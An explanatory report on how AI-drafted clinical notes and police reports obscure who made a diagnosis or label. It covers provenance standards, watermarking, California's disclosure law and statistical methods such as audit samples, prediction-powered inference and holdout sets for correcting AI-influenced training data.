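| Source input | The recording, and anything the doctor typed for the scribe | Check whether the doctor stated the diagnosis aloud |
| Draft | "Pneumonia", J18.9 | See what the program proposed |
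| Final text | "Likely pneumonia", J18.9 | See what the doctor signed |
| Edits | "Likely" added at 10:31 | Separate the doctor's changes from later ones |
| Reviewer | The doctor's identity and role, and the time of signing | Compare how different people review drafts |
| Judgement before the draft | None recorded | Tell whether the label is independent |

The draft and the final text show that the code came from the program and that the doctor didn't change it, but they don't show whose diagnosis it was. If the doctor told the patient "you have pneumonia" in the recording, the scribe only wrote down the doctor's judgement. If the doctor never named the disease, the scribe inferred it.

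The last entry is the hardest to obtain because doctors would have to change how they work. If the doctor had chosen a diagnosis before the draft appeared, that choice would be an independent human label, even though a machine wrote the note. Without that earlier choice, an accepted code may reflect agreement, anchoring on the draft, or haste. Hospitals could ask for an early judgement for only a random fraction of patients, as Adam and colleagues suggest.

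### How the code loses its history

A diagnosis code such as J18.9 (pneumonia, unspecified organism) can lose the record of who wrote it at several points on its way to a dataset. If an AI scribe runs on a phone, the doctor pastes its text into the health record, and the record software may log only that the doctor's account added text. If a colleague copies the diagnosis into next month's note, the copy gets a new author and date.

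Exporting the data can separate the code from its history even when the hospital has stored both. Many hospitals exchange data in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), maintained by the standards organisation Health Level Seven (HL7). FHIR divides a patient's record into small units called resources, such as a diagnosis or a blood test. The history of a diagnosis is stored in a separate Provenance resource that points to it, so a program that requests only the diagnosis won't receive its history. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025), a post on a health-data privacy blog, lists some remedies. The hospital can tag the diagnosis as a hint to look for its provenance, or store the provenance inside the diagnosis resource, or the program can request both together.

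Some formats do not use separate provenance records. HL7's *US Quality Core Implementation Guide*, which covers data for measuring the quality of care, puts authorship in the fields of each resource. The record of a diagnosis then includes the doctor's name but not the draft or the edits.

The last step is extraction, when a code such as J18.9 becomes a "1" in a research dataset. The code's history is lost at this point unless the research team adds columns for provenance. Many datasets lack even a general description of where their labels came from. ASPE's *Approaches to Developing Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets and Areas for Future Research* (2026), a report for the US health department, identified 27 public datasets of clinical text. Fewer than half came with documentation of how they were built or annotated.

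### A label for AI-influenced health data

HL7 is developing a standard way to mark such data. The November 2026 draft of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires the label AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", on every resource that AI has influenced. A hospital can also attach the label to one element of a resource. One of HL7's examples labels only the code for a bacterial infection of the blood, and a detector would not work on a code alone.

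The label does not record how much AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result, so an unread draft and a carefully corrected one are labeled the same way. An earlier version that HL7 put to a ballot had a code for content that AI reported and a clinician then reviewed and asserted. HL7 has since removed its experimental provenance codes, apparently including that one.

A Provenance resource can hold most of the missing details, including the model and version, links to the prompt and patient data that the model received, and the identity of a human verifier. But the resource is optional, and HL7 warns that AI may have been involved even when there isn't one. HL7's list of details worth recording includes human review, but not whether the reviewer judged the case before seeing the draft.

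In July 2026, HL7 left the AI label optional because labels might have adverse effects in some settings, but a later draft made it mandatory. A mandatory label makes filtering simpler, but HL7 defines AI very broadly, including any computer-based logic that might affect later confidence in the data. A program that picks out medical terms from a note would count, as would one that writes the whole note. A developer who discarded everything with the label could lose many diagnoses that doctors made themselves.

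A missing label also doesn't prove that a person wrote the entry. The system that produces the data declares whether AI was involved, and the guide provides no way to check. The guide also doesn't yet support HL7's older formats, version 2 messages and CDA documents. If a doctor typed in a chatbot's answer, the software would have no record that AI was involved.

### Logs and signatures

An audit log lists actions in a computer system, such as "this account requested a draft at 10:28". It can show that someone used the scribe and when they signed. If it also records when the draft first appeared on the screen, it could show that a doctor had entered a diagnosis before then. But a log normally stays in the system that created it, so the research team that receives J18.9 two years later won't have it.

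Signed metadata can travel with the record. The scribe's software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the text, and uses a secret key to sign the hash, the model's name and the time together. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the text and details are exactly what the key's owner signed, but not that the details were true. When the doctor corrects even a typing mistake, the signature no longer matches the text, so the system has to sign the draft and the final version separately and link them. If someone copies only the text, the copy has no signature.

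### Watermarks and word choice

A statistical watermark is part of the text itself, so it survives copying and pasting. Shih, who proposes marking all AI-assisted entries, cites a design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model chooses each word, a program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words. (Real systems use word fragments instead of whole words.) The program makes the green words slightly more likely. The division changes after every word, so a reader notices nothing unusual. Someone with the key can check for the watermark by repeating the divisions and counting the green words.

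If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text will be about half green. Suppose the watermark raises this to 70%. The strength of the evidence then depends on how long the text is and how much of it the doctor changes. Each word the doctor substitutes is green only half the time, and so is the word after it, because its colour depended on the word that was replaced.

| AI-written text | Expected green words | Chance of at least that many in unmarked text |
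|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 1 in 130 million |
| 200 words, 18 replaced | 133 | 1 in 560,000 |
| 200 words, 50 replaced | 120 | 1 in 350 |
| 20 words, unedited | 14 | 1 in 17 |

The second row is close to the median note in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, where doctors changed 9% of the words. A watermark could therefore survive typical editing. If 50 words were replaced, a hospital that wanted to catch the note would have to accept about 2,800 false alarms per million human-written notes. A closed support ticket may have fewer than 20 words, too few for reliable detection.

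These figures are optimistic for medical text, because a watermark works only where the model has a real choice of words. "The patient reports" and "the patient describes" mean much the same, so the model can favour either. After "Streptococcus" in a note about pneumonia, the next word is almost certainly "pneumoniae", whatever its colour. Drug names, doses and stock phrases leave similarly little choice.

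A diagnosis code leaves the program no freedom to choose its wording. If J18.9 is the right code and is red, the program can mark the entry only by choosing a different code, which would change the diagnosis. Even if the software treated the five characters as separate choices and all five were green, that would be weak evidence of a mark, because it would happen by chance once in 32 times. Codes therefore need a label or another form of metadata.

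### Draft One and the missing first drafts

Draft One, a product of the police equipment company Axon, writes a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. In July 2025, the digital rights group EFF reported that Axon did not save the draft. Once an officer had pasted the text into another company's record system and closed the window, nobody could compare the AI's draft with the officer's final report. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". Another Axon employee argued that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to keep every draft either. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, while Draft One combines the work of two parties.

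The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they were unable to list the reports written with Draft One, an AI tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because each one ended with a disclosure that staff could search for. A developer could use the same disclosure to separate AI-drafted reports from the rest, and would have to guess without it.

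California has since required police to disclose AI use and keep the first draft. LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025) shows that the bill became law on October 10, 2025. The resulting *Penal Code section 13663* has applied since January 2026. Police agencies must require AI-assisted reports to name each program used and to include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the program and which footage it processed.

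The legislature passed the law to promote fairness to defendants. In a press release from the California State Senate, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warns that police narratives too often "become the default truth". Developers give the narratives a similar status when they turn reports into labels, so the law also helps anyone tracing where those labels came from.

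Axon now offers a feature that saves the unedited draft, but not the versions between it and the final report. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the feature is available only in the United States and is off by default. An agency can have drafts deleted along with the related footage, but Axon advises against this for agencies that must keep reports longer than footage.

Comparing the first draft with the signed report shows what the officer changed, but it can wrongly attribute the officer's own words to the machine. Draft One lets officers type or dictate details before it writes the first draft. It works these into the draft and doesn't store the originals, although the log shows that the officer supplied some. If an officer types "the driver smelled of alcohol", the sentence appears in the first draft as if the machine had written it. California's law requires agencies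 to identify the footage but not to keep what the officer typed or dictated.

The amount of editing is also poor evidence of careful review. Agencies can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, and moving words around counts as a change. They can also have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which officers must delete before submitting. An officer can delete these sentences without checking details such as the address.

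Editing rates may soon be harder to compare over time. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a plan to derive style rules from pairs of drafts and finished reports, keeping only rules that appear in more than 60% of an agency's pairs. Future drafts would already include the usual corrections, so officers would change less even if they read just as carefully. Axon restricts the rules to style and formatting and promises to delete its temporary copies of the reports within six hours. California allows vendors to access police data to improve accuracy or refine their systems, but does not allow them to sell it.

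The law covers programs that write narratives from recordings or an officer's dictation, but it appears not to cover programs that only suggest an offence category. This is another gap for anyone who extracts labels, because the suggested category can be used directly as a label.

Prosecutors elsewhere have set their own rules. EFF reports that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, decided not to accept narratives written with AI assistance. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use. Neither approach works unless officers admit to using AI or the software records it.

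### Rules for health records and feedback loops

American health-record rules have no close equivalent to California's police law. Medicare's signature rules, for example, don't require a note to identify who transcribed it. ASTP/ONC's *United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7* (2026), a federal list of standard data for exchanging health records, has four provenance elements: author, author's role, time and organisation. The author may be a device, so a hospital could name its AI scribe. But the list has no separate element for a draft, an edit or a review. If the diagnosis code J18.9 arrives with only the doctor's name, the recipient can't tell that a program suggested it.

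A proposed federal rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health-record software and no longer require vendors to disclose AI "model cards", which describe how a model was developed and tested. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the criteria marked for removal include audit reports. Hospitals would still have to log activity under a separate federal security rule. Model cards wouldn't show who chose a particular code, but they could help a developer understand the errors of the program that suggested it.

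Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against such loops. This covers a coding program that keeps retraining on codes it suggested. It is less clear whether it covers a new model trained on notes from another company's scribe, since neither program necessarily learns while in use. A scribe that only writes notes may not count as high-risk. The article doesn't specify what information a hospital has to keep.

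Under the Act's original schedule, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026, in areas such as policing, and on August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to no later than December 2, 2027, and the second to no later than August 2, 2028.

### An archive without AI

Shih's Data Purity Standard goes further than any of these rules. It would require a tamper-evident mark on every AI-assisted entry and have hospitals keep "Human Vaults", separate archives of signed records made without generative AI. Developers would train clinical language models only on the vaults. A committee in each health system would control access and check whether the archive represents different groups of patients. Shih presents the standard as exploratory and discusses several objections to it.

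Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for new records. The scribe software can add the mark without any work from doctors, and storing the draft and version number it already has is a modest task. The expensive part, as Shih acknowledges, is adapting old record systems and getting different vendors' products to preserve the mark. Shih uses "watermarking" for both changes in word choice and attached metadata. A hospital would need the metadata for codes, and might also watermark the wording of long notes in case someone copies only the text.

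The loss of data is more serious. Suppose a hospital writes 100,000 notes a year and a certain disease appears in one note in 10,000. The vault gains about eight notes on the disease each year if scribes draft 20% of all notes, but only about one if they draft 90%. The remaining notes may also be unrepresentative. Emergency doctors have mostly used scribes for less urgent patients, so a vault of emergency notes would contain too many urgent cases.

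Old human records also contain old prejudices, and Shih worries that a protected archive would preserve them. The proposed checks could reveal that a group of patients is missing, but would be less likely to reveal that doctors had underdiagnosed a well-represented group, because the record would include fewer cases of the disease in that group.

Shih's last concern is that busy doctors will verify records with a routine signature. Excluding AI-drafted text partly addresses this, but it doesn't make the remaining labels independent of AI. A report that a radiologist typed after seeing a model's suggestion could enter the vault even though the suggestion anchored the radiologist's judgment. A discharge summary could also enter if a doctor wrote it by hand but took the diagnosis from an earlier AI-drafted note.

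The marks are therefore better than strict separation. If hospitals keep AI-drafted records with their full provenance, a developer can exclude them for one label, use them for another, and look up the draft when a result seems odd. A vault would be most useful for testing, where a smaller set of records may be enough, but only if it also shows what each doctor had seen before making the diagnosis.

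## How many independent human labels are needed

A hospital can measure how wrong its AI-influenced labels are with an audit sample, a random sample of cases that people label without seeing any AI draft. A few hundred of these labels can correct a rate or a test score. They don't correct the other records, so they are less useful to a developer who wants to train a successor model.

### Correcting a rate with 500 charts

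Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. In a hospital archive, the recorded labels can play the part of the predictions. The estimate is the mean of the recorded labels plus the mean difference between human and recorded labels in the audit:

corrected mean = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

Here N is the number of records, n is the number audited, f is a recorded label and Y is the independent human label for the same case. The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second measures the bias.

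Suppose 10,000 records show a condition in 8.2% of patients. Auditors label a random 500 cases and find nine patients whose condition the record missed, and nobody whom the record wrongly lists. The mean difference is 9/500, or 1.8 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 10.0%. Its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (Y − f)/n + variance of f/N)

With these figures, the margin is about 1.3 points. If the hospital ignored its records and used only the audit, in which 50 of the 500 patients had the condition, it would estimate the same 10% rate with a margin of 2.6 points. It would need about 2,100 audited cases to reduce the margin to 1.3 points.

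The records help because they are usually right. The audit only has to estimate how often they are wrong, and the errors vary less from patient to patient than the condition itself does. The method does not require knowing why the errors occur. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of labels needed for an audit falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the recorded and true labels. The table applies the paper's formulas to a condition that affects 10% of patients, with a target margin of one percentage point and a very large archive.

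| Quality of the records | R² | Audit labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Records not used | – | 3,460 |
| Catch 50% of cases, no false entries | 0.47 | 1,820 |
| Catch 82% of cases, no false entries | 0.80 | 680 |
| Catch 95% of cases, no false entries | 0.94 | 190 |
| Catch 82% of cases, but also list 5% of healthy patients | 0.48 | 1,790 |

False entries are expensive because most patients are healthy. In the last row, every 1,000 records contain 45 false entries alongside 82 correct ones.

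These figures rely on a refinement that gives the recorded labels less weight when they are less informative. The hospital has to estimate that weight from the audit, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the refined method can do worse than the audit alone. For normally distributed data, the refined method helps only if the correlation between recorded and true labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 audited cases and 0.04 for 500.

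*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that estimates can be more precise when researchers keep a language model's probabilities instead of only its most likely label. A pneumonia code that the model assigned with 55% confidence is more likely to need correcting than one it assigned with 99%, but researchers can't tell them apart if only the code is stored.

### Why the audit must be random and blind

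If the auditors in the example had checked only charts that listed the condition, they would have found no errors. All nine missed cases were in charts that didn't list it, so the audit would have left the rate at 8.2%. Charts that doctors volunteer, or that patients complain about, are unrepresentative in other ways. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) warns that when the chance of getting a label depends on the unknown answer, every method it reviews is biased, including an analysis of the audit alone. If the chance depends only on something the hospital has recorded, such as the clinic, weighting can correct the bias.

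The auditors also need to work without seeing the draft or the recorded label. Suppose seeing both anchors them, and they notice only three of the nine missed cases. The corrected rate is then 8.8%, and the margin shrinks to 0.9 points because the records appear to contain fewer errors. The narrower range, from 7.9% to 9.7%, excludes the true rate of 10%.

A third condition is that the model was not trained on the audited cases. This matters when a vendor trains its model on the hospital's own data, because the model may do unusually well on cases from its training set, and the audit will then underestimate its errors elsewhere. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show with housing data that it produces margins of error that are too narrow. Developers can avoid it by auditing fresh cases, or by training several versions of the model and auditing each one only on cases it did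 not train on.

### When the auditors are wrong

Independent auditors make mistakes too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulated 50,000 records, of which two people audited a random 10%. When the correction treated the auditors' majority label as the truth, its 95% interval for the condition's frequency contained the true value in only 43% to 82% of simulations. Intervals for how strongly the condition was linked to a patient characteristic never contained the true value. Taking a majority didn't fix this because the auditors tended to get the same difficult cases wrong.

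When an expert reviewed a random share of the audited cases, with a known chance of review for each, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Adding the ordinary auditors' labels to the expert's reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% in two of three scenarios, but helped very little in the hardest one.

Chew and Williams suggest auditing 10% to 20% of records and sending 10% to 25% of those to an expert. For 10,000 records, that means 1,000 to 2,000 audits and 100 to 500 expert reviews. The expert should see more of the cases on which auditors disagree, but also some on which they agree, to catch mistakes they share. The method can't remove the expert's own bias, which is a practical problem for labels like arthritis in the knee X-ray study, where the three experts barely agreed before they discussed their differences.

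### Correcting a test score

The same calculation can correct a model's measured accuracy. For each test case, f is 1 if the model's answer matches the record, and Y is 1 if the answer matches the independent human label. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the method to automatic scores and notes that the corrected score is unbiased when the weight is fixed, even if the automatic score is biased.

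In the earlier example of two pneumonia programs, half of the test labels were copies of the current program's answers, so it scored 90% and the better program scored 82%. Suppose the test set has 10,000 cases, the hospital audits 500 of them, and the audit results match the true rates.

| | Current program | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the records | 90% | 82% |
| Corrected score | 80% | 90% |
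| Margin, audit alone | ±3.5 points | ±2.6 points |
| Margin, simple correction | ±2.7 points | ±2.8 points |
| Margin, correction with the best weight | ±2.7 points | ±2.1 points |

The audit ranks the two programs correctly. For the rival, though, the simple correction is slightly less precise than the audit alone, because the contaminated labels so often differ from the rival's correct answers.

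Automatic scores can also help choose which cases people label. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on collections that already had human judgements, revealing only the judgements for the cases each method selected. The basic procedure sorts cases into ten groups by automatic score, labels the same share of each group, chosen at random, and weights the group averages by group size. Adding the best fixed correction to this procedure reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

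Labelling a larger share of some groups sometimes helped more, but it could make results worse when the automatic judge gave confident ratings and people's judgements still varied. AI-drafted records could easily have this problem, as when a fluent, confident report describes an abnormal scan as normal. Liu and colleagues also found that scoring each system more accurately didn't always make it easier to pick the best one. A hospital choosing between two programs should therefore plan the audit to measure the difference between them, and test both on the same audited cases.

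### Finding enough rare cases

Suppose 100 of 100,000 patients have a rare disease. A random audit of 500 patients has a 61% chance of including none of them, so it could provide almost no evidence about whether AI-drafted notes miss the disease.

A targeted audit uses other evidence to choose which records to check. Suppose an abnormal blood test flags 2,000 patients, including 80 of the 100 with the disease. The hospital audits 250 flagged and 250 unflagged patients, chosen at random within each group. It can expect to find ten cases among the flagged patients it audits. Each of these patients represents eight flagged patients in the archive, so the hospital would estimate 80 cases in that group. Without this weighting, it would count ten cases in 500 and estimate that 2% of all patients have the disease, 20 times the true rate.

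The number of cases in the unflagged group is much harder to estimate. Each audited patient there represents 392 others, so a single case would add 392 to the estimate. If the auditors find none, there could still be more than 1,100 cases in that group. To be reasonably sure that there are fewer than 100, the hospital would have to audit about 2,900 unflagged patients and find no cases. Targeting therefore reduces the number of audits needed to find examples of a rare disease, but ruling out a large number of missed cases still takes a large audit.

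*Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes* (2019) warns that a very specific flag may lead auditors to only one kind of patient, and suggests using several flags of different strictness. *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints* (2026) reduces the number of labels needed by treating flagged patients as confirmed cases and checking only a sample of the rest. That would be unsafe for AI-assisted billing codes, because in one hospital system fewer than 20% of the coded anaemia cases met the clinical criteria. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) directs human labelling towards cases where the model is uncertain, but it must still give confident predictions some chance of review, or confident mistakes would never be found.

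### Choosing what to train on

In the example with 10,000 records, the audit corrected the rate but found only nine of about 180 missed cases. The other 171 or so patients still have the wrong label, and nobody knows who they are. A developer who wants to train a model on these records has several options, but all of them need some independent labels to work well.

The AI scribe from the earlier example mislabels every patient with an unusual form of a disease. After review, 70% of those labels are still wrong, while doctors working alone mislabel a random 20% of patients. Suppose the archive contains 100 patients with the unusual form, 80 with AI-drafted records and 20 with human ones. Then 56 of the AI-drafted labels and 4 of the human ones are wrong. Because 60 of the 100 labels are wrong, a model that learns the most common answer mislabels these patients.

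Training only on human-written records solves this, since 16 of the 20 human labels are right. But the developer has to know which records humans wrote and discard four-fifths of the cases, including common ones that the scribe labels correctly.

Down-weighting keeps all the records but gives the AI-drafted ones less weight. In this example, the right answer outweighs the wrong one if each AI-drafted label has less than 0.375 of the weight of a human one. At a weight of 0.25, human labels make up half the total weight, the low end of the real-data share that He and colleagues suggest. At 0.5, the wrong answer has more weight. The developer can't find this threshold without independent labels for patients with the unusual form, and the best weight will differ for other conditions.

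Noise models try to estimate how reliable each source is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a 1979 method that estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, and later versions that also allow for difficult cases. These models can go badly wrong if they use a single error rate for each source. In the example, the signed AI drafts are 96.5% accurate overall and the doctors are 80% accurate. If a patient has one label of each kind and the model assumes independent errors, it gives the AI-drafted label about 2.4 times the weight of the doctor's, but for the unusual form the developer needs the doctor's label to have more weight.

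*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that several imperfect labels can replace trusted ones if their errors are independent once the method accounts for known features of the case. A doctor's label doesn't meet this condition if the doctor has read the AI scribe's draft. Labels from two AI scribes may not meet it either, since different products often make the same types of error.

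Developers can also use the audit in training. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a version of prediction-powered inference that uses a small real dataset to estimate and correct the bias of machine labels. This is the most principled way to use the whole archive, but it is limited by the number of relevant cases in the audit. If 5% of patients have the unusual form, a random audit of 500 includes only about 25 of them.

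Ordinary test results may not show which method of handling uncertain labels is best. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared ten such methods for predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. The models did about equally well on patients whose outcome was known, but made very different predictions for patients who had died after doctors withdrew life support. Developers of models trained on AI-drafted records should therefore use some of their independent labels on the kinds of patient for which the methods lead to different predictions.

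### Keeping some cases free of AI

An auditor can reread an X-ray years later, but can't check what a social worker saw in a fridge on a home visit or tell whether a patient would have developed sepsis without treatment. Where later checking is impossible, the institution has to collect independent labels at the time, by keeping AI out of a random share of cases.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies this question for models that predict a patient's risk. Doctors treat a random group of patients without seeing the model's score, and developers retrain only on that group. A larger group gives a better model but leaves more patients without its help. In an example based on pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, there are about 400,000 pregnancies between updates. Two methods put the best group size at 10,271 and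 13,313, or roughly 3% of the total. If the model's squared error is inversely proportional to the size of its training set, the best group size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients would require a group only twice as large.

These figures come from published rates and synthetic data and apply to a model that changes treatment, so the best share for an AI scribe could be quite different. In their simulations, Colacci and colleagues removed affected patients from the training data. This avoids withholding anything, but the removed patients aren't a random group.

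Withholding a useful score has an obvious ethical cost. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways to choose the group:

- Choosing patients at random gives the most representative data, but they lose a possible benefit without having agreed to it.
- Choosing whole hospitals or regions treats neighbours alike, but makes the quality of care depend on where people live.
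- Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers are rarely typical, and the groups that volunteer most bear most of the risk.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that giving every patient the score can be worse than withholding it from some, because every patient then depends on a model that becomes less accurate. They accept that this argument fails when leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable. Chislett and colleagues add that consent alone doesn't justify exposing someone to serious harm.

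Withholding AI drafts of notes is usually less of a burden. If an unaided note takes one extra minute, writing 5,000 notes a year without drafts takes about 83 extra hours of doctors' time. Where the AI might catch something the doctor would miss, such as a small pneumothorax, the hospital can ask for the doctor's judgement first and then show the AI's answer, so that no help is withheld. This doesn't work when the AI warns of an outcome the doctor can prevent, because once the doctor acts on the warning, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

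### Watching a model that changes its own data

Independent human labeling also has to continue after deployment, because both the model and the way people use it can change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that the effects of a feedback loop may not be visible at first.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) simulates a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors offer a follow-up appointment to patients with a high predicted risk. If these appointments work, fewer of those patients return, so the model looks worse than it is. A monitor that did not account for this was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, partly because the model had looked worse from the day it was deployed, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

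The researchers compared six better procedures. These tracked the accuracy of predictions overall, their accuracy within groups of patients, or whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group. Each used data either from ordinary care or from patients whose follow-up the researchers had assigned at random. Checking for overly extreme predictions detected problems most reliably. Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients who got a follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected those who didn't, because it left fewer patients without one. A hospital may therefore be able to monitor such a model without withholding follow-up, if its records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. This is a demanding assumption that the hospital can't test.

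*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more basic check, an intervention test of whether a model's predictions are changing outcomes at all. Hospitals could repeat the test at intervals, since the result may change, but the procedure does not cover what to do after a positive result.

For written and anchored labels, a hospital can repeat the audit. Suppose it draws another 500 random charts and investigates if at least 15 contain a missed case, compared with nine the first time. If the true rate of missed cases has doubled from 1.8% to 3.6%, the audit has about an 80% chance of finding at least 15. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. But at 50 charts a month, the audit would take ten months, and a vendor may update its scribe several times in that period.
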